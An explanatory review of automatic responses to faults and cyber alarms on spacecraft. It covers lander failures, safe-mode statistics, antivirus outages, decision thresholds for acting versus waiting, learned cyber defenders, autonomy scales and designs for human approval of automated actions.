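NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December 1999 as it tried to land. It could not transmit during the descent, so investigators worked out the cause from tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the most probable cause was a false signal from the sensors in its legs.

The lander had sensors to detect touchdown so that the engines would stop as soon as it reached the ground. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the jolt could make the sensors signal a landing. The software stored that signal and acted on it later, when it began checking for touchdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the engines shut down about 130 feet (40 metres) up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour. A test on Earth should have caught the fault, but technicians had wired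 the touchdown sensors wrongly and did not repeat the test with the correct wiring, Warwick reported in FlightGlobal.

This explanation is probable but not proven. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures that the review board considered plausible, including a landing site too rough for the design and loss of control during descent.

The cause of the Schiaparelli crash is much clearer, because the lander kept transmitting until just before impact. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent it to Mars in 2016 to practise landing. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gave this sequence for 19 October, in universal time:

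1. At 14:45:23 Schiaparelli deployed its parachute and began to swing. The swing was faster than its motion sensor could measure, so the sensor reported that it had reached its maximum.
2. The software assumed that Schiaparelli was rotating steadily at that maximum rate, when it was really swinging back and forth. The calculated attitude was soon wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down.
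3. At 14:46:19 the radar switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn the distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about -0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become a height of nearly 4 kilometres below ground.
4. A check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After more than five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because Schiaparelli could not land without it.
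5. At 14:46:49 it released the parachute. The thrusters started two seconds later and stopped after three seconds, at a height of about 3.7 kilometres.
6. Schiaparelli hit the surface at 14:47:28, at about 150 metres a second.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* adds that the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds and that the lander switched on the equipment meant for use after landing.

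Schiaparelli had the kind of cross-check that Hitomi lacked, and it detected that two sensors disagreed. The failure came afterwards, because a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong, and the designers had planned for an error in the radar but not in the attitude estimate. The software also had no rule that a height below ground must be an error. Proof Labs' CROO detector, which is meant to find intruders by comparing sensors, would face the same problem of deciding which sensor is wrong.

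Neither lander's engine shutdown was a response to a suspected fault, so these cases are less like cyber-response than Hitomi is. But they show how little time an automatic action can leave for a correction. Schiaparelli hit the surface 34 seconds after its engines shut down. Engineers had more time during the first test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019. A clock error at the start of the mission kept the capsule from reaching the International Space Station, but engineers found a separate fault during the flight and sent up a correction. Without it, the capsule's two parts might have collided when they separated, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025).

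### The record of safe mode

Accident reports give a misleading picture of automatic protection because few people write about safe modes that work. Kepler, NASA's planet-hunting telescope, entered safe mode twice in its first two months of science, on 15 June and 2 July 2009. *Kepler Science Operations* (2010) traces both events to two radiation-sensitive parts in the computer's reset circuit. The computer was probably working properly both times, so these events were close to false alarms.

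Each event caused the loss of several days of data. It also switched off the telescope's camera, and the change in temperature disturbed the measurements for some days after the camera came back on. Engineers then changed the recovery procedure to keep the camera on after such a reset. Kepler's engineers had planned to lose up to 12 days of science a year to safe mode.

Safe mode can have lasting effects even when the spacecraft survives. ESA's star-mapping satellite Gaia had several levels of safe mode and reached the deepest one twice, in June 2017 and February 2018. Both times it automatically turned to point straight at the Sun, although its axis of rotation was normally kept 45 degrees from the Sun. *The First Look of Gaia* (2026) lists safe modes among the events that had a profound longer-term influence on the instruments. Gaia went on observing until 2025. Juno lost most of a Jupiter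 flyby to two safe modes in April 2025, but SatNews reported that it was back to normal by 10 April.

The best statistics come from the 240 interplanetary safe-mode events that Pujari and colleagues used in their model. An earlier paper, *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018), fitted curves to the time between events and the time spacecraft took to recover. After one event, the chance of another within 400 days was about 80%. The better-fitting curve, a mixture of two distributions, implies a median gap of about 140 days between events and a median recovery time of about two days.

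Pujari also puts the chance that a spacecraft recovers within 72 hours at roughly 72% to 75%. This seems to be a mistake, because the published parameters of the mixed curve give 74.5% at 96 hours and only about 65% at 72 hours.

The data cannot show how many of the 240 events were false alarms, because none of Pujari's five categories of cause (environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown) separates a real danger from a harmless trigger. Kepler's radiation-triggered resets might count as environment or as hardware, and a software event might mean that the flight program had failed or that a limit was too tight.

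In *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*, Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019) estimated that safe modes block 4% of nominal operations, or about two weeks a year. They call this a lower bound because other problems can interrupt a mission without causing a safe mode. Pujari's mixed curves imply that a spacecraft would be out of service only about 1.4% of the time, based on an average gap of about 247 days and an average recovery of about 83 hours. The missing cascades, and perhaps some missing long recoveries, could explain part of the difference.

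Amini and colleagues argue that the remedy is more automation. They think software that diagnoses faults and plans around them on board could avoid the effects of about half of all safe modes and give each mission about one more week of operations a year. But their estimate assumes that the onboard diagnosis is correct, and Hitomi's software acted promptly on a wrong one.

At either rate, safe mode seems worthwhile for ordinary faults. A mission loses a few days a year but survives failures that might otherwise end it. Nobody can calculate the exact benefit, because the data do not show how many of those spacecraft would have been lost without safe mode.

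### Security software that disabled the computers it protected

Security products on Earth have failed in the same way on a much larger scale. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many of its basic services, as a virus. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus program quarantined or deleted the file. The computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

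McAfee withdrew the update within hours and said that it had affected less than half a percent of its business customers. Among them, the University of Michigan's medical school reported that 8,000 of its 25,000 computers had crashed. Computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to visit many of the machines to restore the file and install the corrected update.

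The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent new detection data to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. The data made the program look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

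Many of them crashed at every restart, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a minimal mode, called safe mode in Windows as it is on spacecraft, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days later.

McAfee's case is the closer match for a false cyber alarm, because its program wrongly identified a healthy file as hostile and acted on that error, while CrowdStrike's program never got as far as raising an alarm. Both cases show that a supplier's mistake can disable thousands of machines at once, and that a defence can block the delivery of its own correction.

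Recovery in both cases depended on physical access to the computers, which satellite operators do not have. To recover, a satellite that restarted before it could accept a command would need protected software or a second computer that the faulty update had not reached. Satellite operators have one advantage over McAfee's customers, because they can usually decide when to send an update and try it on one satellite first.

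### What carries over to cyber-response

A mistake in the response itself is equally dangerous whether the alarm concerns a fault or an attack. The error in Hitomi's thruster table would have been just as dangerous if a suspected intruder had triggered the safe mode. The same is true of a response that relies on a failed part or that the operators have never rehearsed.

The average gap of 247 days between safe modes cannot be used to predict how often an attacker would cause them. Pujari's curves treat safe modes as independent events, which is a reasonable simplification for those caused by radiation, ageing parts and human mistakes. But an attacker who finds a way to force a spacecraft into safe mode can do it again as soon as the operators have recovered it.

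Attacks can also differ from accidents in their timing. Hitomi's trouble began just after a ground contact because the turn happened to end then, and more than two and a half hours passed before the next station received telemetry. Although some faults are more likely during manoeuvres, only an attacker can deliberately choose such a gap.

Independent sensors protect less well against an attacker than against an accidental fault. A Sun sensor would have exposed Hitomi's error because it did not depend on the faulty estimate. Two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same time, but an intruder on the spacecraft's internal message channel might be able to falsify the readings of both.

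Fault management also has better evidence than intrusion detection. Many of its limits concern physical quantities, such as temperature, battery voltage or the momentum in a wheel, and engineers can calculate or measure where the danger begins. Hitomi's wheels were in fact close to their limit when safe mode started. An intrusion detector relies on behaviour that may be harmless. Safe mode's good record is therefore weak evidence that an automatic response to a cyber alarm would do as well.

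The two kinds of response can have conflicting aims. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (2026) describes ordinary safe mode as built more for robustness than for security, and gives two ways a satellite that rejects every command can fall back to it. Some designs enter safe mode automatically when no valid command has arrived for a set time. Others accept an unauthenticated command to enter safe mode, which the international standard for protecting space links advises against. The timer is harder to abuse, but someone who blocked the operators' signals for long enough might trigger it without sending the satellite a valid command.

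## When acting at once is better than waiting

An automatic response can damage a healthy spacecraft, but an attack can also do damage while the software waits for instructions. Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing between acting at once and waiting, although the numbers it requires are hard to get. The evidence in this section is mostly arithmetic and tests on simulated or emulated computer networks. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on a spacecraft in orbit.

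### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, B the loss that the action averts if it is, and C the loss that the action causes if it is not. If the software acts, it averts a loss of pB on average and causes a loss of (1 − p)C. Acting beats doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose restarting a computer would prevent a loss of 50 if an intruder is on board and cause a loss of 1 if nobody is. The software should then restart the computer whenever the probability of an intruder is above 1/51, or about 2%, even if 49 of every 50 alarms are false. In the earlier illustration, 15% of a detector's alarms were real if it misfired on one check in a million, and only 0.2% if it misfired on one in 10,000. The software should therefore restart the computer when the first detector raises an alarm, but not when the second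 does.

If the same alarm came during orbit insertion, when a restart could lose the mission, C might rise to 500. The threshold would then be 500/550, or about 91%, and neither detector's alarms would justify a restart. An attack at that point could also do more harm than usual. If B rose to 500 as well, the threshold would be 50%.

Safe mode interrupts the mission whether or not the alarm is real, so B must be the damage that safe mode prevents minus the harm from the outage. B can therefore be negative. In Umbenhower and Sahakian's satellite simulation, rebooting the camera and entering safe mode both scored lower than doing nothing against a real attack, so no value of p would have justified either. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) similarly finds that, for computer systems in general, responding during an attack can do more harm in the long run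 than the occasional security failures it prevents, even with perfect detectors.

### What waiting is worth

If the spacecraft doesn't act at once, operators can usually still investigate at the next ground contact. Bailey and colleagues recommended that the spacecraft and the ground each keep a log of commands and look for anomalies separately. Operators can then compare the commands they sent with those the spacecraft received. If the link is too slow for the full list, they can compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. A suspicious command missing from the ground's log probably came from someone other than the operators. If the log contains it, an engineer may be able to explain it, unless an intruder in the control centre sent it.

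Suppose operators can tell at the next contact whether an alarm is real, and the action will still work then. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the extra damage a real attack would do before that contact, and C the damage done by acting on a false alarm. The expected damage is pL from waiting and (1 − p)C from acting now, so the software should act now only if p exceeds C / (L + C).

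The threshold therefore depends on when the next contact is. The table uses a C of 1 and an assumed damage rate of 5 units an hour during an attack, up to a maximum of 50.

| Time until the next contact | Extra damage from waiting (L) | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 9% |
| 10 hours or more | 50 | 2% |

Onboard software usually has the contact schedule, so it could make this adjustment itself. The threshold would stay at 2% throughout for an attack that does all its damage within a minute, while an attack that only copies old files might never justify acting before a contact. Waiting is also less useful if one pass is too short for operators to determine whether the attack is real.

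Responders on ordinary networks face the same choice. *Cybersecurity Incident Response*, a set of research slides, covers when defenders should stop investigating an intrusion and start containing it. It also covers which computer they should inspect next, and with which tool, if they keep investigating.

### Sandia's decision model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for repeated choices of this kind, in which the true state of the system is hidden and each observation may be wrong. Software using a POMDP keeps a probability for every possible state, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected result over the current and later steps.

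Cole and Outkin (2023), in *AI-POMDP Modeling for the Cyber-Defense of Joint Ground Station and Satellite Systems*, proposed using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to defend satellites and their ground stations. They introduced the method with a textbook example in which a player faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can also listen first, which loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time.

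In the formula's terms, B is 10 and C is 100, so opening a door pays only if the player is more than 91% sure that it is safe. At the start the player is 50% sure. The best play is as follows:

1. The player listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The right door is now 85% likely to be safe, but opening it would lose 6.5 on average.
2. The player listens again. If the tiger seems to be on the left again, the right door is 97% likely to be safe, and opening it would gain 6.7 on average.
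3. If the second reading disagrees with the first, the two cancel out and the player is back at 50%.

The player should therefore keep listening until one side is ahead by two readings, which takes about 2.7 readings on average. The player has to listen longer when readings are less reliable. If each were right only 65% of the time, opening a door would not be worthwhile until one side was ahead by at least four.

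In cyber defence, the hidden state is whether an intruder has reached a particular computer. Checking the logs corresponds to listening, and blocking or repairing the computer corresponds to opening a door. Unlike the tiger, an intruder can move to other computers while the defender checks the logs, so the model must also include the probability that the attack spreads at each step.

Cole and Outkin's satellite model first assumes a permanent link between the ground station and the satellite. The solution is a chart that gives the best action for each state of belief and shows which belief each observation leads to next. An onboard computer could follow such a chart with very little calculation.

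Real links are intermittent, and Cole and Outkin considered two ways to handle this. One was to run separate decision-making programs on the satellite and on the ground, which they thought too complicated because each program would track parts of the system it did not need. They preferred to split the model when contact ends, so that the satellite and the ground station each keep only their own probabilities, and to merge the two sets at the next contact.

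The researchers' prototype defended an emulated industrial control system. They described its responses to simple attacks, such as scanning and code injection, as "reasonable and explainable". They had not tested the satellite model, and they listed detailed satellite models and simulated attacks on them as future work.

The industrial work explains why Sandia chose this method. Cole, Bailey (of Sandia) and colleagues (2022), in *POMDP Modeling for Cyber-Defense of Industrial Control Systems*, said that large sets of attack data are extremely hard to obtain and that software cannot learn by trial and error on a live plant. They therefore took the probabilities and costs from experts, so the model's decisions are only as good as those estimates. Cole (2021), in *Cyber Decision Support System for Industrial Control Systems*, listed resilience to errors in the model as still under investigation.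 In the first tests at working plants, the team planned for the software only to advise people.

### Reporting minor alarms and acting on severe ones

In 2019, Bailey and colleagues proposed a much simpler tiered rule that uses no probabilities or estimated losses. The spacecraft acts at once on severe alarms and reports minor ones to the ground, which in effect means waiting for the next contact.

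The two examples fit the formula well. In the case of the locked command receiver, waiting loses little because the attacker has not got in. With known malware in the flight computer's memory, p is high and the damage may spread quickly.

The rule is less reliable when a severe alarm is probably false. Severity describes how much damage an attack could do, which affects B, but it doesn't measure p. An anomaly score measures how unusual an event is, and unusual events are often harmless. Suppose a severe rule has B = 50 and C = 1, but only 0.2% of its alarms are real. The tiered rule would act on every alarm, even though 0.2% is below the 2% threshold for acting.

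Bailey and colleagues also did not give the anomaly scores that separate the two levels, or suggest changing them during a critical manoeuvre. SPARTA's guidance is to choose countermeasures according to the type of attack and the mission's priorities, which is closer to the formula here.

### Cost-based response on ordinary networks

Computer security researchers were comparing the costs of attacks and responses well before anyone proposed this for spacecraft. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost. If the response cost is higher, the system should usually only log the event.

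The action threshold is the response cost divided by the damage cost, if the response stops all the damage and a false alarm costs no more than the response itself. The last column shows this threshold for several of their categories.

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider gains full control of a computer | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Logged-in user gains full control | 100 | 40 | 40% |
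| Outsider gains ordinary access in one step | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| A few packets crash a system | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Quick scan for weaknesses | 2 | 5 | Never act |

These thresholds are far above the 2% in the earlier example because the response costs are high relative to the damage. Lee and colleagues' rule for responding compares the response cost with the damage as if the alarm were certainly real, so it does not use p. Elsewhere, they count the cost of a false alarm as the response cost plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate work. They trained detectors to minimise the total cost, which lowered it on data from a simulated military network.

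*A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (2007) uses a similar comparison to start a response before an attack has finished. Debar (2015), in *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, describes an index similar to return on investment. It subtracts the cost of running a response from the damage the response prevents, then divides the result by that cost plus the collateral damage. The index cannot evaluate doing nothing, because the denominator is then zero. This is a serious gap for spacecraft, where the main alternative is often to do nothing until the next contact.

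### Responses that software learns

In a newer approach, reinforcement learning, a program develops its own policy by trying actions in a simulator and adjusting its behaviour according to the score it receives. In the best recent test, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker worked through the network for two hours while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait.

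The cost of each run combined the value of the machines the attacker had taken over with the value of those the defender had made unavailable, so lower is better. The focused attacker headed for one payroll server, and the exploring attacker moved around more randomly. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees present.

| Defender | Cost against focused attacker | Cost against exploring attacker |
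|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy, trained with detection errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the focused attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. The ordinary learned policy was good at stopping the attack, but 89% of its cost came from machines that it had shut down or cut off itself. For each type of attack activity, the alert rules had a false-alarm rate of about 3.3% per time step when employees were present and 1.7% when they were not. Employees' work roughly doubled the costs of the fixed rule and the ordinary learned policy against this attacker.

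Training with false alarms and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1%, made the software wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary learned policy. The software did better than doing nothing against the exploring attacker, but would have done so against the focused one only if attack damage had counted about 3.4 times as much. Nyberg and colleagues consider the approach far from practical, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alarms.

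The human defenders avoided most false alarms and did far better than any software against the exploring attacker. But there were only five of them, and they could watch the network throughout, while satellite operators are often out of contact with their spacecraft.

Two mishaps during the project are relevant to spacecraft. In an early version, cutting a machine off from the network also stopped its security logs, so the defender could no longer monitor the machine it was protecting. A response that removes evidence makes the next decision harder. In another set of runs, the attack tool was broken and did almost nothing, but the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the error only when they tested a defender that took no action.

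Reinforcement learning still requires choosing B and C, because the scores used in training usually contain them. Designers often deduct points for every compromised computer and every defensive action. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that the relative size of these deductions may be arbitrary. They compared such scores with simpler ones in two simulators, using networks of 2 to 50 computers. In the simulator with the larger networks, the best results came from a score that gave a point when no computer was compromised and took one away when all of them were.

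Agents trained on the simpler scores also used disruptive actions sparingly, even without an explicit penalty. However, the researchers judged performance by the number of compromised computers, so their main measure does not capture the harm from an unnecessary response, which on a spacecraft could mean losing the whole mission.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The probability p depends on how often attacks happen, and nobody has good figures for spacecraft. Consider a detector that checks once a minute, gives a false alarm on one check in 100,000 and catches 95% of attacks. If attacks come once a century, 0.2% of its alarms are real, compared with 15% if they come once a year. With a threshold of 2%, the right decision therefore depends on an attack rate that the designers would have to guess. *Cyber Resilience for Space Systems* (Vugrin, 2019) puts data on how satellites perform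 in normal conditions and under attack at the top of a list of research needs.

The losses are also hard to estimate. Debar makes this point about the impact of an attack with and without a response, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attempts to put a figure on every cost usually give misleading results. They recommend judging relative sizes instead, which suits the action threshold because it depends only on the ratio of B to C. Designers can also start from the share of alarms that are real and calculate the ratio an action needs. If 0.2% of alarms are real, the loss an action averts in a real attack has to be about 500 times the loss the action causes.

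Some actions could pass that test. Suppose a satellite has ten years of service left, and entering safe mode on a false alarm would interrupt service for 9.5 hours, the length of SOLAR-1's outage. If every attack would destroy the satellite and safe mode would always prevent this, the ratio is about 9,200 to 1 and the threshold is about 0.01%. Entering safe mode would then be right even with a poor detector. If only one attack in 100 would destroy the satellite and the rest would do little harm, the threshold rises to 1.1%. Advocates and critics of automatic response could agree on the formula but disagree about the action because they expect different attacks.

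The formula uses one value of C for the cost of a false restart, whenever the alarm comes, but an attacker who provokes alarms on purpose can choose the moment. Suppose C is 1 on an ordinary day and 500 during a critical manoeuvre, and the spacecraft spends 1% of its time in such manoeuvres. If alarms come at random times, C averages about 6 and the threshold is about 11%, with B still at 50. An attacker would wait for a manoeuvre, when the correct threshold is 91%.

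Software could raise its threshold during manoeuvres, but an attacker who learned this could launch a real attack then, when the software would be less likely to respond. Even when an induced alarm is correct, the response can still do the harm, so for the formula to give the right answer, p has to count only attacks that the action would stop.

Gathering more evidence helps less when an intruder may be able to falsify it. In the tiger problem, two agreeing readings make the tiger's position 97% certain only because their errors are independent, and an intruder may be able to falsify both. Vugrin's group at Sandia was working on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who adapt to each other, in 2019. But the satellite model that Cole and Outkin proposed in 2023 is a POMDP, so its attacker follows fixed probabilities instead of adapting to the defence.

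## When a person must approve the action

When software waits before acting, it is usually waiting for a person's approval. How much this protects the spacecraft depends on how soon the person can respond and how well they judge the alarm. Nobody seems to have published a trial of human approval for cyber-responses on a working spacecraft, so the evidence here comes from engineering standards, orbital calculations, laboratory experiments and fighter jets.

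### Four ways to involve a person

Designers can choose among four arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody answers.

| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The software recommends a response and a person decides | Nothing happens |
| Veto window | The software announces a response, then waits a set time for a person to cancel it | The response goes ahead |
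| Supervision with override | The software acts at once, and a person can stop or reverse the action | The response stands |
| Approval in advance | People approve a fixed list of responses and their triggers beforehand | The software uses the list without asking |

A mission can approve some responses in advance and require a person's agreement for others. For example, it might let the software refuse a single suspicious command but require a person to agree before the software changes an encryption key.

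Ryan Roberts of Deloitte has described approving responses in advance for later versions of Silent Shield. This avoids waiting for approval during an attack, and engineers can simulate each response and debate it for weeks before accepting it. But they have to decide without knowing the circumstances in which it will be used. A restart that looked harmless in a design review may happen during an engine burn.

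### Where autonomy scales place these arrangements

Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, propose a scale of spacecraft autonomy from 0 to 5, modelled on the scales for cars and aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

| Level | What the spacecraft may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enter safe mode by itself, with the ground deciding everything else |
| 1 | Report on its own condition and surroundings |
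| 2 | Forecast risks and plan countermeasures, which an operator must start |
| 3 | Act on faults and risks without the ground's approval, but not on mission plans |
| 4 | Make and carry out mission plans, while the ground checks on a regular schedule |
| 5 | Set its own mission parameters, with occasional oversight |

Approval before each action is level 2, and the other three arrangements are level 3 because the software can act without anyone approving the action at the time. The scale therefore puts a spacecraft with three carefully reviewed responses at the same level as one that devises its own.

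The level an action requires is also a poor measure of how much harm it can do. Entering safe mode is a level 0 ability, while autonomously refusing one suspicious command seems to need level 3. But entering safe mode on a false alarm stops the whole mission, whereas wrongly refusing a command usually loses only that command.

Ground approval can come from software instead of a person. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) extend the scale of spacecraft autonomy to the ground segment, where software at level 3 acts on faults and risks without human approval. A level 2 spacecraft that sent its plans to a level 3 ground station could respond to an alarm with nobody involved. Baker and Phillips suggest that the ground may be the best place to start adding autonomy, because engineers can test and adjust algorithms there faster than on a satellite.

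European projects use a different scale, set by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2025), with four levels of autonomy for running a mission. At E1 the ground controls operations in real time, at E2 the spacecraft follows a stored schedule, at E3 it reacts to events, and at E4 it replans its work to reach a goal. Approval before each action is closest to E1, and the other arrangements are closest to E3.

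The match is loose because these levels describe ordinary operations. The previous edition, ECSS (2008), had two separate levels for faults. At F1 a spacecraft puts itself into a safe state, and at F2 it also resumes its mission. The 2025 edition requires onboard software to start recovering from a fault without the ground. The ground must still be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and it must control the return from safe mode, so people exercise control mostly after the software has acted.

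Under the 2025 edition, once a spacecraft has started to enter safe mode, only certain high-priority hardware commands may interrupt it, so a veto has to arrive before then. The edition also requires designers to set a minimum reaction time for the ground, in hours, and the mission may never require a faster response. If the spacecraft's safety depends on someone using the veto, the veto window has to be at least that long.

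### What approval costs in time

*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a thesis on using language models to control spacecraft, lists situations in which NASA sees a case for deciding on board, including when a spacecraft must decide faster than the communication link allows. Whether the link is too slow for a person to approve an action depends heavily on the orbit.

A satellite in low orbit with one ground station might have five ten-minute passes a day, starting at 00:00, 01:35, 03:10, 12:00 and 13:35. If an alarm went off at a random time, it would take about four hours on average before a person could see it. If it went off just after the last pass, it would take more than ten hours.

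That is only the time to reach a person. If operators can't decide before the pass ends, their answer has to wait for the next one. The average delay then rises to about six and a half hours, and the longest to almost 12. Bailey and Tinney expect capable attackers to strike when telemetry is hard to get, so the longest delay may be a better guide than the average.

A short veto window would rarely help on this satellite. With a 30-minute window, only about 14% of alarms raised at random times would come during a pass or soon enough before one for an operator to see them in time. For the other 86%, the software would wait half an hour and then act without any operator being able to veto it. To give operators a chance to veto every time, the window would have to be more than ten hours long.

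With enough ground stations for a satellite to pass over one on every orbit, the longest wait for contact would be about an hour and a half, and radio links between satellites could cut it to minutes.

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometres up, so one ground station can stay in contact with it all the time. A message and its reply take about a quarter of a second, so almost all the delay in getting approval comes from waiting for a person, and it depends on staffing. An operator at the console might answer within five minutes, but an engineer asleep at home will take longer.

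For a deep-space probe, signal delay matters less than the contact schedule. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a question and its answer take at most about 45 minutes to travel. But a probe with one eight-hour contact a week is out of touch for 160 hours at a time. An alarm raised at a random time would wait about three days on average before the probe could transmit it.

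The Sun can also block communication when it lies between the Earth and the probe. ECSS recommends that a deep-space probe be able to survive in safe mode without contact with the ground for the longest such period plus ten days. For Mars, where operators usually stop sending commands for about two weeks, that comes to more than three weeks.

If an attacker made a 1-newton hydrazine thruster fire continuously, it would burn roughly half a gram of fuel a second, so the same attack would consume very different amounts in the three cases.

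| Spacecraft | Wait for an answer in the example | Fuel burned meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary, operator on duty | 5 minutes | 0.14 kg |
| Low orbit, one station | Up to 10 hours | 17 kg |
| Deep space, one contact a week | Up to 160 hours | 265 kg, or the whole tank if it holds less |

On the geostationary satellite, the software could request a person's approval before closing the valve. On the others, it should close the valve first, unless the spacecraft is performing a planned burn.

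Most disruptive responses on a geostationary satellite, including restarting, switching computers and entering safe mode, can wait for a person's approval. The exceptions are responses to attacks that finish within seconds, such as a command that turns off the only working receiver. Even then, the software could hold the command and ask the operators whether they meant to send it, which would delay a legitimate command by a few minutes.

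In low orbit, software reloads and key changes are good candidates for human approval, because a mistake can take many passes to repair or lock the operators out permanently. But waiting for approval leaves an intruder with a stolen key in place for some hours. Holding back a dangerous command or stopping a program that is draining the battery usually cannot wait, but these actions do less harm when the alarm is false.

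A probe cruising between planets can leave even more to its operators, provided it can reach a stable state by itself, because little else is urgent. During an orbit insertion there is no time to wait for approval, so engineers have to decide beforehand which alarms, if any, may interrupt the burn. ECSS requires that ground operators be able to disable individual functions, so a team could switch off the cyber trigger during the burn and leave safe mode available for ordinary faults.

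### When the control centre is compromised

Human approval protects the spacecraft only if the approval comes from its operators. Bailey and Tinney warn that the ground systems may be compromised, though they do not count how often this has happened.

An intruder in the control centre could exploit each arrangement. If every action needs approval, the intruder can refuse the right response or hide the request. A veto window lets the intruder cancel the response, and supervision lets the intruder reverse it. Approval in advance is harder to defeat during an attack, but someone who can upload new settings could edit the list of approved actions.

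An automated defence that the ground cannot disable conflicts with the ECSS rule that lets the ground disable any autonomous function. Operators need this power because a detector with a wrong limit may otherwise keep triggering responses. But an attacker who takes control of the ground gains the same power. No arrangement removes this conflict, though designers can make the power harder for an attacker to use.

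One way to stop an intruder from approving an action is to send approvals through a separate channel, with a different key, computer and, where possible, ground station from those that carry ordinary commands. An intruder in the main control centre would then see the request but could not answer it. The alarm also has to reach the approvers separately, because if they learn about the spacecraft only from data that the main centre passes on, the intruder can control what they see.

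With two-person approval, the spacecraft acts only after two people have agreed using separate credentials. Existing space practice is similar but less strict. ECSS's 2008 edition required at least two separate commands for mission-critical functions, usually one to arm and one to execute, and the 2025 edition suggests a similar pair for disabling automatic safe mode. Requiring two commands helps prevent accidental errors, but an intruder who can send one can probably send the other.

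Two-person approval takes longer and is less often available. If each person is ready to answer in 90% of passes, and their absences are independent, both are ready in 81%. The mission would miss its approval in about one pass in five, compared with one in ten if it needed only one person.

If one person can cancel a response, one stolen account can block the defence, but if cancelling takes two people, a false response is more likely to go ahead because one of them is away. A mission with little ground contact might reasonably require two people to approve a cryptographic key change but only one to cancel a restart.

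### When operators tire of alarms

Before the F-16 fighter had automatic protection against hitting the ground, engineers fitted it with six manual warning systems, one after another or side by side. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they often warned pilots too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. Burns, whose team worked on the automatic replacement, said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite all six. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in flying could have hidden a benefit, but that seems unlikely for all six systems.

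Approval requests could fail in the same way. With the 53 false alarms a year in the earlier example, an operator who refused every request without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss every attack. A fleet of 100 satellites with that detector would send operators about 15 requests a day.

ECSS has rules that reduce this load for ordinary faults. Software must not act on a single sample, must not send the same exception report on every cycle while a fault lasts, and must have limits wide enough to avoid false triggers. A cyber detector could follow all three, though its limits would be much harder to set.

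### When operators trust the machine too much

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a test of this with students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but the instruments were always right.

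Students using the aid noticed only about six in ten of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed nearly all of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

Flight controllers have far more training than these students, and usually more time, but experienced staff can still miss a check. JAXA's staff ordered the upload of Hitomi's faulty thruster table without confirming that anyone had simulated it.

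Adding a second approver may not do much to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that crews were just as likely to miss events and to follow wrong advice. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but not less likely to miss events. Two-person approval therefore protects better against a stolen account than against a plausible but wrong recommendation, particularly if both people look at the same screen.

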